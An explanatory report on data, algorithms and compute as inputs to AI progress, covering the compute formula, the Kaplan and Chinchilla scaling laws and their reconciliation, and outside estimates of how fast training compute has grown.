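# Data, Algorithms and Compute: The Inputs to AI Progress and Whether Their Returns Are Diminishing

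## The three inputs and what "diminishing returns" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its dominant form is deep learning, in which the program is a large network of simple numerical units. Chatbots, image generators and most other widely used AI systems use deep learning. The three inputs to such a system are data to learn from, algorithms that do the learning, and computing power ("compute") to run them. Developers have greatly increased or improved all three since about 2012, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about how much progress further increases will bring.

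Ben Buchanan, a scholar of technology and national security who later advised the Biden White House on AI, called the three inputs "the AI triad" in a 2020 paper for CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. He summarised the field in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He contrasted this with expert systems, the previously dominant approach, in which programmers tried to write human knowledge in a form a computer could process. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on what grandmasters had supplied beforehand. A machine learning system finds patterns in the data without such instruction.

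As Buchanan noted, computer scientists had long used this division. OpenAI's 2018 analysis, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, opens with the same three factors, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) credits the surge of interest in AI after 2010 to big data, better machine learning methods and more processing power. The division is still standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, names compute, algorithmic advances and data as the drivers of progress at the frontier.

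### What the inputs are

Buchanan's example was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI announced in May 2020. It is still a good example because OpenAI published most of the details, which developers of leading models now rarely do.

GPT-3 was trained on text. A language model processes text as tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word, and learns by predicting the next one. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes how the engineers started with 45 terabytes of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discarded almost 99% of it. That left 570 gigabytes (Buchanan gives 540), or about 400 billion tokens. They added books, Wikipedia and a collection of linked web pages, and used the better sources more often. During training, the model went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but processed less than half of the Common Crawl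 text. A developer who wants "more data" can therefore add new text, clean up the old text or repeat the best of it, and there is no reason to expect the same return from each.

"Algorithms" is the loosest of the three terms. It covers the architecture, which is how the network's units connect. GPT-3, for example, is a transformer with 96 layers, and nearly all current language models are transformers. The term also covers the optimiser, which is the rule that turns prediction errors into small adjustments of the network's parameters, and the training recipe, which includes how many tokens the model processes between adjustments and how large each adjustment is. When Buchanan writes of a clever algorithm with 175 billion learned parameters, he conflates the learning algorithm, which OpenAI's engineers wrote, with the parameters, which are numbers produced by running that algorithm on the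 data. Better filtering of text could count as either data or algorithms, and many estimates of algorithmic progress include it.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, meaning single additions or multiplications). OpenAI pointed out in 2018 that compute is much easier to quantify than data or algorithms, which is probably one reason it dominates the debate.

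Buchanan correctly reports that 88% of readers found some of GPT-3's text convincingly human. That figure is for a single news article, about a split in the United Methodist Church, which was the most deceptive of the set. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* gives the fuller result. About 80 Americans per model judged whether short articles were written by a person or a machine. They were right 52% of the time for GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%, and 76% of the time for the smallest model in the family, which had 125 million parameters. All eight models in the family trained on 300 billion tokens and shared one basic design, so the drop from 76% to 52%, though not entirely steady, is a fair picture of what adding parameters, and the compute to train them, achieved in 2020.

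Developers use the inputs in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of a huge text collection, which for a leading model now takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI tested GPT-3 without any further training. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples, human ratings of its answers, or automatic checks of whether a proof or a program is right. The last stage is inference, when people use the finished model. Recent "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so more compute at inference also improves performance. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more pre-training, but that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and inference. A measurement of the returns to pre-training compute therefore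 covers a smaller part of AI progress than it did in 2020.

### Counting the compute

A rule of thumb gives the compute that goes into training a language model:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published this formula in 2020, and it is now used well beyond chatbots. For example, *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) uses it for models of molecules instead of timing the chips, so that differences in implementation do not distort the comparison.

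The six is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter per token in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. In the backward pass, the computer works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This requires two sets of derivatives, one for the parameters and one for the intermediate values that pass between layers, and each set takes about as much computation as a forward pass. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) uses the same split to count compute in post-training.

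For GPT-3, the calculation is 6 × (175 × 10^9) × (300 × 10^9), or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. OpenAI's figure is 3.14 × 10^23, because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. A machine performing 10^15 operations per second would need ten years to finish.

The rule is approximate, partly because it leaves out attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to the others. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that attention typically uses less than 10% of the total compute in models of that generation. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counted the operations of Meta's three Llama 2 models in more detail and got totals 12%, 13% and 20% higher than the rule gives, with the largest gap for the largest model. Errors of that size hardly matter when comparing totals that differ by factors of ten or a thousand. A larger error is possible with designs that use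 only part of the network for any given token, where N must count only the active part. For this reason, OpenAI multiplied by 3 instead of 6 for Google's T5 models.

The same reasoning gives the compute needed to run a model. Inference needs only the forward pass, so each token takes about 2N FLOP, or 350 billion for GPT-3. A model has therefore used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on, which for GPT-3 is 900 billion. A hundred million users at a thousand tokens a day each would reach that total in nine days, which gives developers a strong motive to keep models small.

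### How the inputs combine

The rule gives the amount of training compute, but the same amount can train very different models. The table's figures come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and the ratio of tokens to parameters is calculated from them.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.14 × 10^23 |
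| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.46 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.63 × 10^23 |

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained both Gopher and Chinchilla with nearly equal compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and four times as much training text, and it performed better across a wide range of tests. Gopher was too large for the 325 billion tokens it was trained on. The inputs are complements in this sense, because a larger model needs more data, and compute used only to increase size is partly wasted. OpenAI had chosen the same imbalance for GPT-3, training much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual, because the scaling research of the time recommended it.

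The inputs are also substitutes, since a better algorithm reduces the compute needed for the same result. The standard example is AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found in 2020 that researchers could train a network to AlexNet's level with 44 times less compute than in 2012, which meant the compute needed had halved every 16 months. Over the same period, hardware improvements at the pace of Moore's law would have cut the cost by a factor of only 11.

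In economics, diminishing returns means that each further unit of one input adds less output *while the other inputs stay fixed*. This is hard to measure in AI because companies rarely hold any input fixed. A new model usually comes with new data, new methods and a different amount of compute, so comparing it with its predecessor shows their combined effect. Bengio and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Someone who considered only compute would conclude that its returns had turned negative.

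### Three claims under one name

A second difficulty is that people use "diminishing returns" for largely unrelated claims. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, distinguishes three of them. The scaling law might bend, the yearly increase in training compute might slow, or each tenfold increase in compute might yield less practical value. He believes the last two and doesn't dispute the views of people who deny the first.

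A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, data or compute. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not trained on. Scaling laws have diminishing returns in the ordinary economic sense. Suppose, for illustration, that every tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of the loss that training could still remove. Halving that loss then takes between six and seven tenfold increases, or nearly four million times as much compute. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* summarises one of Ord's essays as arguing roughly that scaling gives poor returns even if the laws hold, and that progress will soon stall unless AI speeds up AI research or somebody finds a new way to scale.

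The claim that the law *bends* is stronger, because it means that loss falls even more slowly than the law predicts. Researchers can test this in a controlled experiment by training similar models at many sizes and checking whether the largest still fall on the line. GPT-3 was such a test. It extended the known trend by a factor of 100 in compute, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports at most a slight departure from it. Bengio and colleagues write that the relationship has held over six orders of magnitude of model size, but that it is an empirical regularity and may fail at scales nobody has tried.

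Even if the law holds perfectly, progress from scaling would slow if developers stopped increasing their compute so fast or ran out of text. Training experiments can't settle whether that will happen. Answering that question requires records of past training runs and inventories of chips, power, money and data. OpenAI found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest runs had been growing about tenfold a year, and expected cost to end the trend eventually. *On AI and Compute*, a forum post from the debate that followed, argued that bigger AI budgets would have to displace other research spending, which firms would resist. Firms resisted less than the post predicted. OpenAI had estimated that the hardware used for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars, while by 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the cost of compute for one frontier run at about $500 million.

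Whether growth has slowed since then depends on which models one counts. Bengio and colleagues report growth of about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. Ord writes in his October 2025 essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that training compute had stopped scaling up in the previous year or two. He is referring to the models that companies offer as their best. Early in 2026 he estimated, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's leading model had used only about twice the training compute of the original GPT-4, which was then almost three years old.

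The last claim is about value. Loss curves and compute records cannot establish it, because users do not pay for lower loss. The evidence has to come from capability tests, customers' choices and what companies do with their models. GPT-4.5 is the usual example. OpenAI trained it on roughly ten times GPT-4's compute, by Ord's account, and its technical improvement was in line with the scaling laws, yet OpenAI discontinued it, according to Bengio and colleagues. Ord suggests that developers had already used all the books, so the extra data came from places like Reddit comments. That may be right, but a model with more parameters also costs more for every token it produces, so OpenAI could have dropped a better model because it was too expensive to serve, and the withdrawal alone does not show which explanation is correct.

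Doubts about the value of additional compute predate GPT-4.5. Many readers took OpenAI's 2018 figures as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner. Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* that the figures also support the opposite reading. If recent progress had required such enormous increases in compute, then each increase was producing less progress than people had supposed, and progress would slow when the increases did. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on a judgement of how much progress there had been, and Garfinkel was writing more than a year before GPT-3.

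Buchanan told ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* in late 2025 that the scaling laws had held for five years and that he saw no sign of AI progress slowing down. Ord could accept the first claim, and the second would not refute him, because his criticism covers only what a company gets by adding more chips. He says that learning to get more out of existing chips is a different matter. Buchanan's best evidence for the second claim was AlphaEvolve, a Google system that had found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is an algorithmic gain rather than a return on compute.

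## Scaling experiments: how error falls as compute and data grow

Researchers can change one input at a time with small models, which companies rarely do. In a scaling experiment, they train dozens or hundreds of language models that differ in size or in the amount of training text, and record each model's loss on text it was not trained on. They then fit a curve to the results and use it to predict the loss of a model much larger than any they trained. The prediction matters because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once.

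These experiments measure error as cross-entropy loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach zero on real text, because most sentences can continue in several reasonable ways.

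### OpenAI's experiments of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Changing the shape of the network hardly affected the loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

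Loss followed a power law in each of model size, data and compute when the other inputs were plentiful, so multiplying an input by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. Doubling the parameters cut it by about 5%, doubling the data by about 6%, and doubling the compute, if it was allocated well, by between 3% and 4%. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, with no sign of bending at the top.

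Kaplan and colleagues also used these experiments to estimate how to divide additional compute between model size and data. They concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so ten times the compute should go into a model about five times larger, trained on only about twice the data. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." OpenAI followed this advice when it trained GPT-3.

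"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also pointed out that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. Because training data would grow so slowly as compute increased, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The paper put the crossing point at roughly 10^12 parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and described it as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published a few months later, used more than a third of that compute.

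### Chinchilla

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind asked how large a model should be for a fixed amount of compute. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

In their most direct method, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each one, giving larger models fewer tokens. Plotted against model size, the losses at each budget formed a valley, with models that were too small on one side and models that had seen too little text on the other. The best size, at the bottom of each valley, grew as compute to the power 0.49. They got 0.50 by training each size for four different lengths and picking the best run at every level of compute, and 0.46 by fitting one formula to all the losses. They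 repeated the valley experiment on a second collection of web text and on computer code, and got similar results. These results implied that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

The experiments suggested that the best model for the compute DeepMind had used on Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, would have between 40 and 70 billion. Kaplan's formula gives several hundred billion. DeepMind tested the smaller size by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, which took about 190 times the largest compute budget in the valley experiment. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. This is good evidence that Gopher was too big, but weaker evidence for the exact ratio, because Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge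 that Gopher and Chinchilla were their only two comparable runs at that scale.

### Why the two experiments disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much the optimiser changes the parameters at each step. Developers normally lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same long schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, when the rate was still high, so short runs looked worse than they should have. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives a version of this explanation, attributing the error to Kaplan's use of early, unconverged training.

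That explanation is mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then changed the setup one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table shows its exponents on one of two datasets, starting from a reproduction of Kaplan's raw exponent, which was 0.88 before a correction for batch size lowered it to 0.73.

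| Setup | Best model size grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup, reproduced | 0.84 |
| Compute of the last layer included | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each size, no decay | 0.50 |

When counting compute, Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer of the language model, which turns the model's internal state into a probability for each possible token. This understates compute by about 10% for a large model, but by about 90% for the smallest models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating the Chinchilla study at small scale with Kaplan's narrower parameter count, which gives exponents close to Kaplan's.

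Warmup is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warmup of 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For many small models, that was at least as long as the ideal training run, so they needed extra text just to finish warmup. The remaining gap came from settings such as the batch size, the number of tokens per adjustment, which was too large for small models. Matching the learning rate's decay to each run changed the exponent by only 0.03, although Hoffmann had suspected that a mismatch there caused the gap. Porian and colleagues got the Chinchilla result without any decay.

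Each of these flaws affected small models most. A handicap limited to small models gives the fitted line the wrong slope, and the resulting error grows as the line is extrapolated. Kaplan's line still looked very straight, and a later reproduction got an almost perfect fit. A line can therefore fit the tested range closely yet forecast poorly beyond it.

### The loss formula

Lilian Weng's *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, a review from June 2026, describes scaling laws as being, at their core, about how to divide scarce compute between model size and data. The usual formula for doing this is still the one that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed:

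L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text and which no model can remove. A/N^α is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training it on limited text. Together, these two terms are the reducible loss. A and B scale the two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

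The coefficients published in the Chinchilla paper were faulty. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered 240 of the training runs from the position and colour of the dots on one of the paper's charts. The published formula did not fit the recovered data. It also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20, and its margins of error were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. A lead author from the Chinchilla team later confirmed the main cause: the fitting program had averaged errors instead of summing them, and so stopped too early. Rounding added to the error. By then, according to Epoch AI's *Chinchilla Scaling* page, researchers had used the coefficients to estimate carbon footprints, the supply of text and, in Epoch's own work, the compute needed to automate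 research.

The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The fitted formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size term is 0.082 and the data term is 0.075, which together with the formula's constant give a total loss of 1.97. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and, by Hoffmann and colleagues' count, 300 billion tokens, the size term is 0.050 and the data term is 0.132. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the loss by 0.032, but its smaller dataset raises it by 0.057.

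The formula also explains why many developers now ignore the 20-to-1 ratio. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size, trained with the same compute, would have 17.5 billion parameters and use 5.6 trillion tokens. Its reducible loss would be 13% higher than Chinchilla's but still slightly lower than Gopher's, and it would need only a sixteenth of Gopher's compute to generate each token. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, the ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss at a fixed training budget. A company with many users may therefore prefer an overtrained model, meaning one smaller than the ratio implies.

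### What ten times the compute buys

To get from this formula to a law in compute alone, assume that developers always divide their compute in the best way. Training compute is C ≈ 6ND, so at a fixed budget D = C/(6N), and any increase in N means an equal proportional cut in D. At the best size, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from the size term as it lost on the data term. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the condition:

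α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two penalties therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows, with neither running ahead of the other. Combining the condition with C ≈ 6ND gives the best size and the best amount of data:

N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and D grows as C^(α/(α+β))

With the corrected coefficients, these exponents are 0.51 and 0.49, which is the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Putting either one back into its penalty term gives the same result, so the whole reducible loss follows a single power law:

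L − E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The exponent is 0.3478 × 0.3658 / 0.7136, or about 0.18. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by about a third, since 10^(−0.18) is about 0.66. Halving it takes about fifty times the compute, or 2^(1/0.18). The table starts from Chinchilla and applies the law to larger compute budgets.

| Compute, relative to Chinchilla | Reducible loss | Removed by the last tenfold increase | Total loss | Tokens needed |
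|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.157 | | 1.97 | 1.4 trillion |
| 10 | 0.104 | 0.053 | 1.92 | 4.3 trillion |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.035 | 1.89 | 13 trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.046 | 0.023 | 1.86 | 41 trillion |

Kaplan's compute exponent was 0.05, which means that halving the loss would take a million times as much compute. This figure isn't directly comparable with one from the corrected Chinchilla formula, because Kaplan's law applies to the total loss and has no floor, whereas the Chinchilla formula treats 1.82 of Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 as noise. Under that formula, no amount of compute could halve the loss. If Kaplan's law held from that point on, ten times as much compute would reduce the loss to 1.76, below the estimated floor of 1.82.

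### Diminishing returns and steady progress

The returns to compute in these laws fall from the start. With an exponent of 0.18, one extra FLOP reduces loss by only about a fifteenth as much in a run ten times as large. Kaplan and colleagues stated in 2020 that power laws mean diminishing returns, so a new model is expected to improve less per FLOP than its predecessor. The essayist Gwern argues in *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* that people who announce diminishing returns must therefore mean something worse than an extrapolation of the known power laws.

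*Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) offers a practitioner's intuition for why returns fall. Models learn the common patterns in text first and the rarer ones later, and a rarer pattern helps predict fewer tokens. The preface describes a lot of the essay as "vibes".

Progress can remain steady despite falling returns per FLOP if the inputs grow exponentially. Under a power law, equal percentage increases in compute produce equal percentage cuts in reducible loss. If compute grew fivefold a year, the rate that Bengio and colleagues report for the most compute-intensive models, reducible loss would fall by a quarter every year and halve about every two and a half years. If developers instead started with the amount of compute used to train Chinchilla and added that same amount each year, the first halving would take 48 years and the second about 2,300 more.

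*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) starts from the premise that nobody can increase spending fivefold every year indefinitely. Lu separates the computation that a scaling law refers to from the electricity and machine time needed to carry it out. Better chips, lower-precision number formats, sparser networks and better software all increase the computation a company gets from the same resources. Lu's notion of computation is close to what other researchers call effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, but it also includes hardware gains.

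Lu then holds the yearly budget of physical resources constant and lets efficiency double r times a year. After t years, the share of the original reducible loss that remains is:

(1 + (2^(rt) − 1)/(r × ln 2))^(−κ)

Here κ is the compute exponent. If κ is 0.18, a company whose efficiency never improved would still have 65% of its reducible loss after ten years. If its efficiency doubled every two years, it would have 45%, and if it doubled every 16 months, the pace OpenAI measured for image recognition, it would have 35%. At the 0.063 used in Lu's own chart, the loss falls much more slowly, to 86%, 75% and 69% in the same three cases. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on κ, whose value researchers still dispute.

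The formula also overstates progress for a company whose efficiency stops improving. Lu adds up the computation of successive years as if it all went into one model, but developers usually train a new model in months. If each new model used only one year's resources, and neither the annual budget nor efficiency grew, it would have the same compute as the last and scaling would not reduce loss further. The title's claim that efficiency doublings are required follows only if budgets stop growing, and Lu accepts that larger clusters and power supplies can provide part of the growth in compute.

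### How far to trust the extrapolation

The weakest number in the formula is the floor, E, which Besiroglu and colleagues estimate at 1.82 with a standard error of 0.03. Chinchilla's entire reducible loss is only about 0.16, so an error of that size in E would change it by about a fifth. At a hundred times Chinchilla's compute, the change would be more than two fifths. The original, faulty coefficients had a floor of 1.69 and a compute exponent of 0.155, which meant that halving the reducible loss took nearly ninety times the compute instead of fifty. Moving both corrected exponents up or down together by one standard error changes the fifty to between roughly forty and sixty. It is fair to summarize the experiments as showing that ten times the compute cuts reducible loss by about a third, but they don't support a much more precise figure.

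The broad recommendation is more reliable than the individual coefficients. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the main results hold even with sizeable errors in the inputs to the fit. However, Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their data at high compute and warned that they might be overestimating the best size for large models. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues in which this ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

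*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* used 485 published models to estimate more than 1,000 scaling laws, and the forecasts were generally most accurate when they were based on models similar in size to the target. Models that differ only in their random starting point can also produce noticeably different results, so training several small models is sometimes more informative than training one large one. Published fits are often difficult to check. In *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, Li and colleagues surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling, and most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

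A convincing theory could show where the scaling laws stop applying. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had none. Liu offers a partial one in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*. A language model has to represent many more features than its layers have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere, and the resulting error falls as one over the width of the network. Averaging across layers reduces another part of the error. If developers make a model deeper in proportion to its width, its parameters grow as the cube of the width, so an error that falls as one over the width falls as N^(−1/3). This is encouragingly close to the fitted α of 0.348, but the theory was devised after the measurements, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

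Hoffmann and colleagues also had more text than they could use, and none of their models completed a full pass through the training data. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu (2026) object that the laws guiding modern training are calibrated only for this situation. They argue that a developer who runs short of new text has to reuse old text, which requires a different formula. The table's last row assumes that 41 trillion tokens of equally good text exist.

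Finally, loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are irrelevant to any given skill. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a large, varied test collection, yet it scored lower on the MMLU questions in college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. Kaplan and colleagues raised the opposite possibility, that abilities might improve abruptly while loss falls smoothly.

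## The record of growth in training compute

Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss. Much of the record of how often developers have increased compute tenfold consists of outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI keeps the main collection, a database of more than 3,200 AI systems.

### How outsiders estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the database, recommends counting operations when the model's size and the amount of training data are known. For a language model, the count is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. If the model went through its data more than once, the count is multiplied by the number of passes.

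If a developer describes only its hardware, the estimate comes from the chips:

C ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Chips run below their peak speed in practice because they spend part of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they reach, typically 30–50% in large training runs. OpenAI disclosed that training ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations per second. That gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

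The two methods agree fairly well when both are possible. In 2018, OpenAI tried both on AlexNet. Counting the operations in 90 passes through 1.2 million images gave slightly under 5 × 10^17 FLOP, and so did multiplying a third of the peak speed of two graphics chips by the five and a half days they ran. For four other systems, the results differed by roughly 10% to 40%.

The last resort is to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. Researchers take models with known compute, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and read off the compute that the model's score would normally require. Epoch AI did this in early 2025 for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The method assumes that the unknown model learned about as efficiently as the others, so a laboratory with unusually good algorithms will seem to have used more compute than it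 did. It also assumes that more compute improves test scores, so Epoch AI tells users to leave these estimates out of any analysis of whether it still does.

### What secrecy does to the estimates

The leading developers have largely stopped publishing the numbers needed for the first method. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that withhold parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for some of their most resource-intensive models. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, probably in part because the companies with the largest models no longer report them.

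Outsiders can estimate training compute, as the AI Index notes, but without a parameter count and a token count they have to guess at the hardware or rely on test scores. Epoch AI sorts its estimates into three grades, with 90% intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. At fivefold growth a year, those factors equal about 8 months, 17 months and two years of growth. GPT-4 has the lowest grade because its estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP rests on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of the run. Taken literally, its interval runs from twice GPT-3's compute to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. For Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, Epoch AI used a range from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

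Errors like these distort a long trend less than a single estimate. If every estimate at the end of a six-year record were ten times too high, growth of 3.4 times a year would look like 5 times a year. That is a serious error, but it would still be correct to conclude that compute had grown rapidly. The same error would make it impossible to tell whether growth had sped up or stopped in the last year.

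### Fivefold a year

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval of 4 to 6 times), doubling every 5.2 months. The trend in training compute among the five largest models has risen about 10,000-fold.

At fivefold annual growth, training compute takes 5.7 years to increase 10,000-fold, so the total describes growth from 2020 to about late 2025. It may overstate growth even over that period, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025. The fivefold rate is therefore well supported for the first five years of the decade but poorly supported since then, when Ord believes training compute stopped scaling up.

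The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. The table compares the estimated training compute of some of the largest models with what steady growth from GPT-3 would have produced.

| Model | Released | Estimated compute (FLOP) | At 4 times a year from GPT-3 | At 5 times a year from GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | | |
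| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^27 |

The rates of 4 and 5 times a year come from an Epoch AI analysis of models released up to May 2024. Its data already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, so only Grok 4 tests the rates as a forecast, and its training compute is consistent with them. A forecaster in June 2020 would have faced more uncertainty, because the historical rate ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 times a year depending on which earlier models seemed relevant. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP.

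The estimated growth rate still depends heavily on which models are counted. In the 2024 analysis, training compute for all notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. For notable language models, it had grown by a factor of 9.5 a year since the transformer was invented in 2017. Language models grew faster mostly because they started small and were catching up with larger systems, such as game-playing programs. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year after mid-2020, with a 90% interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

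### OpenAI's trend and CSET's warning

Training compute grew faster in earlier years, but that trend ended. In 2018 OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, and had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet and DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. From 1959 to 2012 it had doubled about every two years, close to Moore's law. OpenAI warned against being confident that the new trend would stop soon.

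AlphaGo Zero was an unusual endpoint for the trend because most of its compute went into simulating games to generate its own training data. Epoch AI treats it and the related AlphaGo Master as outliers. Excluding them raises the estimated growth in compute among the ten largest models after 2018 from 3.3 to 4.2 times a year. GPT-3, released two and a half years after AlphaGo Zero, used about 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, but only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

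In *AI and Compute*, a paper for CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated what continuing OpenAI's trend would cost. At Google's cloud prices, the largest model expected by the end of 2021 would have cost $450 million to train. The cost would have passed the $13 billion spent on finding the Higgs boson by May 2023, and the GDP of the United States by June 2026. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, that would delay the last date only to May 2027. They also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and noted that GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied.

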